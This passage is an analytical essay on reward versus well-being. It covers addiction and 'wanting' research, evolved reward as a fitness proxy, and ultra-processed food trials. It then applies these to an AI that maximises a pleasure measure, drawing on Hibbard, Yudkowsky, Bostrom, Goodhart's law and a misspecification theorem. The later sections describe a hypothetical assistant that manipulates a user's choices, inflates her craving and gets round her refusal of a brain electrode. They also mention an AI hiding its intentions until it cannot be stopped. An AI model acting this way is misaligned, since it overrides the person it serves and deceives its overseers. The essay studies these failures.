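*Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) looked at whether the rats put up with the shocks because the laser itself was pleasant, using a larger set of rats. The groups drawn to the rod took about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than two for the controls. In a separate test, about 60 per cent of these rats worked for the laser on its own. The others didn't work for it at all, yet they had touched the rod nearly as often.

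This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the comparison included only 11 rats that ignored the laser. On the last day of the experiment, those rats took around 9 shocks on average and the rest took nearly 16. The differences were not statistically significant, but a comparison with so few animals could easily have missed a real effect. The laser's own appeal may explain some of the attraction, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, especially since Warlow and colleagues found that the laser did not attract rats to a nearly identical rod with no current in it.

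### How drugs can make craving grow

This distinction has had the most influence in the study of addiction. Robinson and Berridge's incentive sensitisation theory starts from the finding that repeated bouts of drug use can make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and its cues. In susceptible people, this change can last for years after they stop. If dopamine produces "wanting" and not pleasure, their cravings should grow while their enjoyment stays the same or declines. The theory also explains why someone can relapse long after withdrawal ends, and without expecting to enjoy the drug much.

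Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. There is also evidence from Parkinson's disease, where some patients taking drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors start to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. Berridge's 2018 review put the proportion at 15 per cent or more, while the 2024 review says that up to 45 per cent may have strong new urges, only some of which become addictions. The patients don't seem to enjoy these activities more than they did before, and the compulsions typically fade when doctors reduce the dose.

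Most people who take an addictive drug do not become addicted. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin do, and that under 4 per cent of people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain develop problematic use. These groups differ in much more than the drug they take, so comparing them doesn't show why the rates differ. Many people who abuse drugs when young also stop by themselves in their thirties or forties. An AI that gave everyone the same drug would therefore affect people very differently, but it might be able to find out who was most susceptible.

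The theory has several critics. George Koob and his colleagues hold that people with addictions mainly take drugs to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge reply that cocaine withdrawal can be mild and that people often relapse when they aren't distressed. Other researchers explain addiction as habit, but Robinson and Berridge argue that finding the money and a dealer every day takes planning and ingenuity. Still others say that drug use is a choice like any other. Robinson and Berridge accept that people with addictions often resist, and that they respond to incentives when they give in. But they think intense "wanting" distorts choices without forcing them, and that few people can resist every temptation in a long series.

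Robinson and Berridge are not neutral in this dispute, and different explanations may be right for different people. But under any of these explanations, an AI could not infer how much a person enjoys a drug from how much of it they take. Even on Koob's account, where each dose does make the person feel better, part of the benefit is relief from misery that earlier doses caused.

### A prediction error that never goes away

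A different explanation starts from the reinforcement learning model, in which the prediction error shrinks to zero as a learner's expectations become accurate. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposed that an addictive drug adds a burst of dopamine that learning cannot cancel. If D stands for the size of this burst, the error in his model becomes

prediction error = the larger of [r + γV(next) − V(now) + D] and D

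The error can therefore never fall below D, however much the learner already expects from the drug.

Suppose a drug gives a real reward of 1 and a burst of 0.2, and nothing rewarding follows it. The learned value starts at 0, and each error moves it by half the size of the error.

| Dose | Prediction error | Learned value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
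| 4 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.25 |

At the fourth dose the ordinary calculation gives 0.15, so the minimum of 0.2 applies instead. From then on, every dose adds 0.1 to the learned value. After a hundred more doses the value would be 11.25, although the drug would still deliver a reward of 1. The learned value of a piece of cheese with the same reward would level off at 1. If the burst were added to the reward, with no minimum, the drug's value would level off at 1.2.

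Redish's model can be tested through blocking, the effect in which rats learn little about a new cue for food that they already expect. In the model, a drug is always better than expected, so rats should keep learning about new cues for it and blocking should not occur. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this with cocaine in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. They taught rats to associate one stimulus with the drug, then added a second. Blocking occurred, which means that the rats had learned to expect the cocaine much as they would expect food.

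This is strong evidence against the original model, at least for cocaine in rats. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises it so that long exposure to the drug raises the level of reward that the brain treats as normal, and this version does predict blocking. Redish moved to a broader theory with Jensen and Johnson in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), which describes addiction as a failure of the decision-making system that can happen in more than one way.

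Redish's formula still illustrates how a learned value could stop matching the reward it is supposed to predict. That possibility is a concern for Sotala's proposal to identify human values with the brain's learned values. If a drug can inflate those values by any mechanism, an AI that read them accurately would still overestimate how much good the drug does.

### Were the electrode patients happy?

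Berridge thinks that the famous brain electrodes may not have caused much pleasure, although they certainly caused "wanting". He points out that the current often made rats eat, drink or mate, which suggests that it made nearby things more attractive to them. People sometimes reacted similarly. When doctors first switched on one woman's electrode, she became so talkative that they couldn't interrupt her. With further stimulation, they reported, she fell in love with two neurologists and tried to hug and kiss people. A man in Cologne said he had never seen the cathedral and planned to go, and he went the next day.

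This explanation fits some of the earlier cases well. Heath's patient with epilepsy most often pressed a button that left him irritable, and his patient with narcolepsy kept approaching an orgasm that never came. But electrodes can also produce pleasure. The patient with narcolepsy said the current felt "good", B-19 reported euphoria, and most of the Amsterdam patients who became hypomanic enjoyed it. Such reports can be wrong, particularly from a man in B-19's position, but there is no good reason to dismiss all of them. Most likely, some sites produce craving, others produce pleasure, and some produce both.

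Experiments on rats also provide direct evidence that researchers can increase pleasure if they aim for it. Berridge's group found small "hedonic hotspots" in rats' brains, each about a cubic millimetre in size. Injecting an opioid or certain other chemicals into a hotspot can double or triple a rat's "liking" reactions to a sweet taste. Dopamine does not have this effect, and an injection just outside the hotspot may increase only "wanting". The hotspots also seem to work as a network, since suppressing one prevents another from raising "liking".

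Pleasure therefore looks harder to raise than craving, so premise 2 has weaker support if the AI's measure is pleasure. Tripling a rat's response to sugar falls short of producing intense, lasting bliss without sugar. However, a capable AI might overcome what is difficult for today's neuroscientists. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), a blog post about electrical stimulation, includes the suggestion that people could work out whether they were stimulating craving or pleasure, and then choose pleasure or both.

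### Four measures for Ana's assistant

Ana's assistant could judge its success by what she chooses, how strongly she craves things, how much pleasure she feels, or how satisfied she says she is.

Suppose first that the assistant counts how often Ana picks what it offers. In the forum post *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Yvain points out that economists often infer what people value from what they choose, although a person may enjoy time with their family more than the phone they work overtime to buy. The assistant could also influence the choice itself. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have one marshmallow now or two if they waited, and they found it much harder to wait when a marshmallow was in front of them. An assistant that controlled what Ana saw, and when, could get her to choose many things she had no lasting interest in, for example by offering her cake when she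 was hungry and shopping when she was upset. She could still plan ahead and refuse, so her choices would partly reflect her considered desires, and this measure would give her some protection that a direct measure of craving would not.

If the assistant measured Ana's craving, it would have little reason to satisfy her. Robinson and Berridge report that rats find a cue more attractive when a reward follows it only half the time than when one always does. To keep Ana's craving high, the assistant might therefore do best to disappoint her regularly. It could surround her with reminders of things she was close to getting, and in the worst case it could make her seek something painful, as the rats sought the rod. Almost nobody would say this made her life better, and a hedonist would object as strongly as anyone, because Ana might feel no pleasure at all.

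A measure of momentary pleasure would avoid that failure, provided it tracked pleasure accurately. The assistant would gain nothing from making Ana want things she didn't enjoy. But it would also score just as well wherever her pleasure came from, and whether or not she ever wanted it. It might leave her lying in bed, enjoying every minute, with no remaining interest in her work or her friends. If someone else fed her, it could even score well with her "wanting" nothing at all, like the rats that enjoyed sugar but would never go and get it.

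If the assistant were rewarded for how satisfied Ana said she was, she could take her whole life into account and give a low score to a week of pleasant stupor or a month of compulsive shopping. But the assistant could influence her answer by asking her on sunny days, lowering her expectations, or persuading her that her life was going well. Her answer might be mistaken even without any interference. Berridge reviews evidence that people sometimes invent explanations for their own feelings and choices, and the cocaine users sincerely misdescribed what they had just done.

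Approving a plan only if several measures all go up would rule out the shock rod and probably the low dose of cocaine, but not an electrode that increased both wanting and pleasure. With such an electrode, Ana might choose the current at every opportunity, crave it when it was off, enjoy it when it was on, and say that she had never been happier, which is close to what happened with B-19.

Ana might well have refused the operation beforehand, but that only helps if the assistant gives her earlier wishes priority over her later ones. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* notes in a footnote that people forced to have the stimulation might then strongly prefer to keep it. The author finds forcing it on anyone repellent, but he doesn't think preferences can settle every case, since a small child may badly want to hold a hot coal. He sees no real reason to count pleasure from a wire for less than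 other pleasure, and he is unsure whether his theory or his intuition is wrong.

If Ana's electrode had produced real pleasure, the complaint that she was only craving something she didn't enjoy would no longer apply. Anyone who still thought the electrode had harmed her would need to defend premise 4 directly, by explaining what a life can lack when the person living it enjoys it and wants it to continue.

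## Evolved reward as a proxy for survival and reproduction

Electrodes and addictive drugs are extreme ways to raise reward, but modern life offers milder ones. People can enjoy sweetness without getting much nourishment, and sex without having a child. This is possible because human reward evolved as a proxy for fitness, which roughly means success in surviving and leaving descendants. A proxy is a measure that stands in for something else because the two have usually gone together. Natural selection has no goals, but it preserves traits that helped past generations reproduce, so most of what people find rewarding once went along with reproduction.

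### Why people don't simply want descendants

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, conclude that a creature that cared only about descendants, and worked out the rest for itself, would beat all its rivals if it fully understood how the world works, but no real animal does. A person would have to know, for instance, that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, how that chance varies with a partner's age and health, and what vitamin A does for the body. Nobody has enough children to learn such things by trial and error. A taste for carrots is much easier to evolve. Even if nobody knows why carrots help, the taste will spread if people who like them a little more leave more descendants.

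Samuelson and Swinkels make the point with a simple model, in which a creature decides whether to eat some food. It estimates δ, the difference that eating would make to its chance of surviving to reproduce. Success is worth 1 to the creature, and the act of eating is worth an extra amount y. It eats when

δ + y > 0

Suppose a creature adds the pleasure of eating, y, to its estimate of how eating would change its chance of success, and eats if the sum is positive. A famine is coming, so eating would raise that chance by 2 percentage points, but the creature doesn't expect the famine and estimates that eating would lower it by 1 point. If it took no pleasure in food, it would wrongly refuse. If y is 0.03, the sum is 0.02 and it eats. The same pleasure would also make it eat when a rival guards the food and it has correctly estimated that eating would lower its chance by 2 points. Selection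 favours the value of y at which both kinds of mistake do the least damage overall, so even a well-adapted pleasure will lead to the wrong choice in some cases.

Creatures do not need to enjoy an action if they can work out that it leads to something they do enjoy. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it has a reason to court, even if courtship is not pleasant. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, describes this as a split between two kinds of information. Evolutionary history has established that food is good for people, but only the individual knows where today's food is. Status plausibly fits the same pattern. High standing would often have brought allies and mates, and people can notice that others respect them long before they could know how many grandchildren they will have.

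### Searching for the best reward function

Engineers write the reward functions of AI systems, whereas animals get theirs from evolution over many generations, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulations to explore which reward functions such a process would favour. They put a learning program in a small artificial world, let it learn from a particular reward function for a lifetime, and counted the fitness it gained. By their definition, the best reward function is the one whose learner gains the most fitness on average, across all the environments it might meet. In a longer account, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

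r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R, with e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

R is the set of candidate reward functions, r is one of them, and r* is the best. P describes possible environments and how common each is, and e is an environment drawn from P. The history h is everything that happens when the learner A lives in e and learns from r. F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over many lives. R includes the option of rewarding fitness directly, so r* can never do worse than that option, and in the simulations it did much better.

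In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the learner moved around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness each time it ate and none for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, although thirst did not itself reduce fitness. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. The difference between these two penalties had to be about right. Some functions made quenching thirst so rewarding that the learner was hardly ever thirsty but didn't eat enough, so it did well by its own reward while its fitness suffered.

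In another simulation, a bird looked for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. Each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird couldn't see it without going there. Singh and colleagues report the average number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

| What the bird found rewarding | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
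| Eating, and doing things it had not done recently | 408.7 |

The bird's method of learning led it to expect food where it had found food before, so a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck. The best reward function gave almost seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating. A third simulation produced something like childhood play. For the first half of its life, the learner lived among boxes that held no food, but the best reward function still rewarded it for opening them. When food appeared in the boxes, the learner could already open them.

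Singh and colleagues conclude that sex and play are both "merely predictors of evolutionary success", although sex is more closely connected to it. The researchers designed the worlds and the learners' limitations, and they searched through lists of reward functions instead of simulating generations of breeding. Their results show how rewarding a proxy can work better than rewarding fitness, but not that human reward is close to the best possible. Proxies help because lives are short and learners are limited. The researchers note that a learner with a long enough life, an unchanging world and a suitable method of learning could manage with a reward for fitness alone.

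Under the formula, a reward function is best only for a particular range of environments, P, so it may become a poor proxy if that range changes.

### A sweet tooth in two food supplies

Suppose a forager always eats the most rewarding food it can find. At first it can find only the first three foods in this table, and later someone introduces sweets. The numbers are invented.

| Food | Sweetness | Bulk | Nutrition |
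|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Roots | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Sweets | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Before sweets are available, a forager that finds sweetness rewarding eats ripe fruit and gets 6 units of nutrition, while one that finds bulk rewarding eats roots and gets 4. Selection therefore favours the forager that likes sweetness. When sweets become available, that forager switches to them, and its reward rises from 6 to 10 while its nutrition falls from 6 to 1. The other forager keeps eating roots and still gets 4 units of nutrition.

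Learning cannot solve this problem, because the forager would only learn to predict the reward from sweets more accurately. The fault is in the reward function, which changes only over generations. If sweets are present in a share s of environments, a forager with a sweet tooth gets 6 − 5s units of nutrition on average, compared with 4 for one with a taste for bulk. Selection would therefore keep favouring the sweet tooth until sweets were present in 40 per cent of environments.

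Biologists call this an evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that served reproduction in past environments no longer does so in a changed one. The sweets are also a supernormal stimulus, an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural object does. A mismatch can occur without such a stimulus. For example, an appetite that prepared people for famine can cause trouble where food is always plentiful, even if the food is no more tempting than it used to be.

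The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied supernormal stimuli in animals in the mid-twentieth century. He made large, bright blue plaster eggs, and birds preferred sitting on these to sitting on their own. He and his colleague Perdeck also studied herring gull chicks, which beg for food by pecking at a parent's bill. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. A bird that favours the bigger, brighter egg will rarely choose badly in the wild, because no natural nest contains a giant blue one. These experiments measured only the birds' behaviour, not their enjoyment.

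### Feeding people ultra-processed food

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 20 adults who stayed in a hospital research unit for 28 days. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly from cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food. The two diets offered the same number of calories and similar amounts of sugar, fat and fibre. People could eat as much as they liked, from portions that provided twice what they needed.

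Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on the first and lost 0.9 kg on the second. The difference in calories shrank a little but was still 459 a day in the second week.

People rated the two diets about equally pleasant, which suggests that the ultra-processed food was not a supernormal stimulus, so delicious that they could not stop eating. Hall and colleagues point to other explanations. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, which may have delayed fullness, and the solid food in that diet had about 85 per cent more calories per gram. The ultra-processed diet also contained slightly less protein, and people may have kept eating until they had enough. The researchers calculated that the protein difference could explain at most about half of the extra calories eaten.

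*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a re-analysis of the same trial, found that people on the unprocessed diet chose a lot of fruit and vegetables, and ate 57 per cent more food by weight but took in fewer calories. As with the forager, the same appetites had different results when the food supply changed. But the forager's problem was an excess of reward, whereas people in the trial may have misjudged how much they had eaten.

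Later trials have had less dramatic results. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, gave 55 adults in England ultraprocessed and minimally processed meals that both followed the government's advice on healthy eating. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) reports a trial in which people aged 18 to 25 followed each type of diet for two weeks and then ate freely from a buffet. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, also reviews a Japanese trial by Hamano and colleagues and a Copenhagen trial by Preston and colleagues.

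| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 20 | 2 weeks | 508 more calories a day on ultra-processed food; weight up 0.9 kg, against down 0.9 kg |
| Hamano and colleagues | 9 | 1 week | 813.5 more calories a day on ultra-processed food; 1.1 kg more weight gained |
| Dicken and colleagues | 55 | 8 weeks | Weight down 1.05 per cent on ultra-processed food, against 2.06 per cent on minimally processed food |
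| Preston and colleagues | 43 | 3 weeks | Higher weight on ultra-processed food than on unprocessed food |
| *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* | 27 | 2 weeks | No overall difference in calories eaten at the buffet |

Participants in Dicken and colleagues' trial lost weight on both the minimally processed and the ultra-processed diet. Before the trial, they had been getting about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, so even the ultra-processed meals may have been an improvement on what they usually ate. They seemed to prefer the ultra-processed diet, although they lost less weight on it. They rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavour and taste, and ten people dropped out while on it, compared with none on the ultra-processed diet.

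In the buffet trial, the two diets had the same energy density and similar nutrients, which may be why they made no overall difference. Participants aged 18 to 21 ate more at the buffet after the ultra-processed diet, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

Other trials have compared ultra-processed diets with each other. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* reports that how fast people could eat the food affected their calorie intake over two weeks. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 young adults ate 196 fewer calories a day on a high-protein version, although they still ate more than they needed. These results suggest that eating speed and protein content explain some of the overeating blamed on processing.

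Researchers disagree about what the trials show. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review, concludes that they agree in showing unfavourable short-term effects. Louie replies that the diets differed in too many ways to single out processing as the cause. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, add that people living at home have not gained weight on the more processed diet in any trial. They also note that obesity in the United States rose from about 12 per cent to almost 35 per cent between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the American diet hardly changed.

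These are good reasons to doubt that processing by itself makes people fat. But the mismatch argument depends only on a weaker claim, that appetite can fit people's needs under one food supply but not another. Hall and colleagues' results support that claim well, at least over two weeks. There is much less evidence that the mismatch arises because modern food gives people too much pleasure.

### Losing fitness and losing well-being

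A couple who use contraception can enjoy sex for decades without having a child. The pleasure doesn't promote their fitness, but if they don't want children, they have lost nothing they care about. Someone who eats compulsively after raising four children may not reduce their fitness, but they feel wretched and their health is getting worse. The reward they get from eating leads them to act against their well-being, meaning what makes their life good for them.

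Discussions of mismatch often treat these two gaps as one. Only a gap between reward and well-being supports premise 4, that the life an AI would produce is bad for the person who lives it. A gap between reward and fitness supports premise 2 at most, because it shows that people can get the reward without the event it evolved to track. An argument that an AI would harm people by maximising sexual pleasure would therefore have to show that those people were worse off, not just that sex evolved for reproduction.

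For the same reason, realigning reward with fitness would not make reward a good target. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function "aligned with evolution" if maximising the reward also maximises fitness. If Ana had such a reward function, an assistant maximising her reward would try to get her as many surviving descendants as possible. That might be a disaster for her, even though her reward would match fitness.

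Reward probably didn't match well-being in the distant past either. Psychologists report that people routinely enjoy their choices less than they expected. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that selection may have favoured this error. A creature that overestimates how good its next success will feel may try harder to achieve it, even if it is often disappointed.

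Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar argument about temptation. Someone who resists a steak on the table may feel worse than if there had been no steak, and this can be evolutionarily useful. People can learn about current conditions, so they are probably right when they judge a hunting trip too dangerous. They are less reliable when they judge that they can safely skip a meal, because a famine may come after many years of plenty. A strong pull from food within reach corrects the second judgment without encouraging reckless hunting. They argue that the resulting inner conflict is not simply a product of mismatch with modern conditions. If so, recreating the conditions in which human reward evolved would not be enough to make it a safe target for an AI.

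### How far to trust mismatch explanations

Human ancestors lived in many different places and climates, and nobody knows in much detail what they ate or how they lived. This makes it easy to invent a past that explains any modern bad habit. That objection is serious for detailed stories, such as claims about why people crave fame, but weaker against the general idea of mismatch. In Singh and colleagues' formula, selection already averages over a range of environments, and a reward function that works in many of them can still fail in one outside that range, such as one with brain electrodes or supermarkets full of sweets, which no ancestor had. The argument about AI also does not depend on reconstructing the past, because researchers can observe directly that an electrode produces reward without food or company.

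Another objection is that evolution did not stop in the Stone Age. In several populations, most adults can digest milk, an ability that spread after people began to keep herds. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that reward functions keep evolving and have no clear fixed point. But evolution takes many generations, while a company can launch a new snack in months. Selection also favours fitness rather than well-being, so it would do little to reduce overeating that harms people only after they have raised their children.

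Culture can respond much faster, through mealtimes, recipes, laws and medical advice. In Dicken and colleagues' trial, people lost weight even on ultra-processed meals when the menu followed official guidance. Outside a trial, though, fewer than 0.1 per cent of adults in the UK follow that guidance in full. Culture can reduce a mismatch, but people may not follow advice even when they know it.

The most important objection is that many modern pleasures are good for people. Recorded music, novels and hot showers had no close counterpart in the distant past, and some may well be supernormal stimuli, but most people's lives are better with them. Defenders of mismatch explanations should accept this. A mismatch is a reason to check whether a pleasure is harming someone, and often it isn't. A person deciding between a good novel and a third dessert can consider what each would add to their life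 apart from pleasure, but Ana's assistant would have no reason to do so.

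## What a capable optimiser would do with a measure of human pleasure

People rarely push a pleasure as far as it will go, because they get bored, run out of money or have other obligations. None of these would stop Ana's assistant. According to premise 3, it would choose the electrode over her friends as soon as the electrode became the easier way to raise its measure. Researchers were debating a similar premise by the early 2000s, after one of them proposed machines whose goal would be human happiness.

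### Hibbard's loving machines

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that laws could not control a very intelligent machine, because laws are ambiguous and the machine might look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines unconditional love for all humans instead. Engineers would train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser into more powerful machines as a source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards.

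Hibbard himself noticed that average happiness can rise when an unhappy person dies. If three people have happiness levels of 2, 7 and 9, the death of the first raises the average from 6 to 8. He therefore warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. Ana's assistant has a single number of this kind. Hibbard's model for a machine's values was a mother, who values each of her children and concentrates on the one who needs her most.

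Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, asked whether Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that the AI could easily tell human smiles from smileys and still count both as smiles. Suppose its training examples are smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats. The rule "smiling human faces" fits all of these examples, but so does a looser rule that also covers smileys, so the examples don't determine which rule the AI will learn. He illustrates this with a story that may be untrue, as he has never traced it to a source. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passed a test on 100 new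 photographs. It did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it, because the researchers' tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Engineers could fix the smiley problem by adding smileys to the training examples, though they would have to think of every such case in advance. But better recognition would not fix Ana's problem. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that recognises human smiles exactly as Hibbard would. He thinks it would behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but that with enough power it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

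The two men had already discussed a case much closer to Ana's. In 2003 Yudkowsky objected that "euphoride", an imaginary drug, would satisfy Hibbard's machine. Hibbard replied in the mailing-list message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that an intelligent machine would consider long-term effects. It would learn to connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, who loves its mother at first for warmth and milk but comes to value much more about her. He said he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never made him consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

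This is a good answer to the objection about crude drugs. Heroin makes many people miserable in the long run, and a machine that looked years ahead would predict that. But the machine would have learned to connect happiness with friends and work because nothing else had ever produced lasting happiness. If it discovered an electrode whose effect never wore off, the same foresight would lead it to choose the electrode. Hibbard's feelings about his wife show that a learner can come to care about more than its original rewards, but not that a machine would. He also had many other reasons not to drug her.

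According to Yudkowsky, Hibbard's revised proposal of 2004 let people's expressions of agreement define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI would then mass-produce whatever it counted as agreement. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defined an AI's goals in terms of its learned model of the world, so that it would gain nothing by deceiving itself. That change would not stop the assistant from implanting the electrode, and neither would better security around Ana's recorder.

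### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants to make happiness an AI's final goal. Bostrom fears "perverse instantiation", in which an AI achieves its goal in a way that its programmers never imagined and would hate. A commentary from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, goes through his examples. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into a grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres. Programmers overlook such plans because they seem absurd, but an AI that compares plans by their results may not reject them for that reason.

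An AI that ranks its plans by the measure and can carry out the top one could do harm without malice or a desire for power. Suppose an evening with friends adds 2 points to Ana's reading and takes the assistant an hour to arrange. An electrode would add 100 points, but finding a surgeon, raising the money and getting round her refusal would take 10,000 hours. The evening then yields 2 points an hour and the electrode yields 0.01. If better technology cuts the work on the electrode to 20 hours, it yields 5 points an hour and ranks first, although the assistant's goal has not changed. Years of good behaviour from the weaker assistant would therefore be poor evidence of how the stronger one would behave.

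Bostrom adds that an AI might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. The IEET commentary warns that accepting this idea has "significant epistemic costs". One cost is that good behaviour would become weak evidence of good goals. But the argument about Ana doesn't depend on deception, because her assistant could openly prefer friends for her this year and an electrode in ten years.

### Goodhart's law

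Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of schools that teach to the test. Exam scores may be a fair guide to students' understanding until teachers concentrate on raising them. Similarly, a university that rewards researchers for the number of papers they publish will get more papers, many of them repetitive or unfinished.

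The main trouble for Ana is that an optimiser can push a measure far outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose researchers follow thousands of people for years, record brain readings between 20 and 80, and find that people with higher readings have better lives by every standard the researchers can think of. Ana's assistant would then have good reason to prefer a plan that moves her from 50 to 60. It would have very little evidence about whether an electrode that takes her to 400 would improve her life, because nobody in the study had a reading above 80.

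More data of the same kind wouldn't help. In the study, high readings went with good lives because friends, health and interesting work caused the readings, and the electrode replaces those causes. Life at 400 might still be wonderful, but the assistant would choose it either way, because it checks only the reading.

### Dividing a budget of 100

An invented example shows how a measure can be useful at first and harmful later. Suppose the assistant has 100 units of effort to divide among stimulation (s), friendship (f) and achievement (a), and that

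well-being = √s + √f + √a

The square roots mean that each good matters most when Ana has little of it. Stimulation is a real good in this example, on a par with the other two. The assistant's measure also responds to all three, but it counts stimulation most:

measure = 3s + f + a

| Stimulation | Friendship | Achievement | Measure | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 14.1 |
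| 20 | 40 | 40 | 140 | 17.1 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 166.7 | 17.3 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 220 | 16.7 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 260 | 15.3 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 296 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 10.0 |

If Ana starts with no stimulation, raising the measure also raises her well-being until the effort is split equally. Anyone who tested the assistant in this range would conclude that the measure worked. Beyond that point her well-being falls, slowly at first. The last step in the table has the worst trade-off, raising the measure by about 1 per cent and lowering well-being by 16 per cent. A person dividing the effort would probably skip that step, but a maximiser takes it because it still raises the measure.

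The result depends on stimulation never losing its effect on the measure. If the measure were 3√s + √f + √a, the assistant would spend about 82 units on stimulation and 9 on each of the others, and well-being would be 15.1. Rossi's mice are relevant here because they showed no sign of satiation.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

The budget example uses numbers chosen to make a point. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about objectives that leave out some of what a person cares about.

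In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, written s. The person's utility, U(s), and a constraint function, C(s), are both continuous and rise with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so C works like a budget, and once C(s) reaches 0 the AI can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute k also has a minimum value, b_k. The AI's objective rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and does not depend on the rest. The AI changes the world gradually, and its objective either reaches its highest possible value or keeps growing without limit.

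They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the measure omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and score higher.

The main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper adds the condition that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with U(s) ≥ u is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, any change to the world becomes either impossible or undesirable if it goes far enough. Under this condition, fully optimising any continuous objective that rises with the attributes it includes will eventually bring the person's utility down to u or lower, however low u is, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. How low the floor must be depends on u, the objective and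 the omitted attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this guarantee fails without compactness. The condition holds, for example, when benefits and costs are additive across attributes, each attribute yields less and less benefit for its cost, and the costs never shrink towards nothing.

The budget example is fairly mild because friendship cannot fall below zero in it, so Ana's well-being never drops below 10. A real social life can be much worse than having no friends, because other people can bully or betray her.

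The theorem describes only what happens in the limit, so it doesn't show how soon things start to go wrong. In an example about a website's recommendations, the designers care about four things and put two in the objective. Overall utility rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two they choose. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective and that the omitted goods compete with the measured ones.

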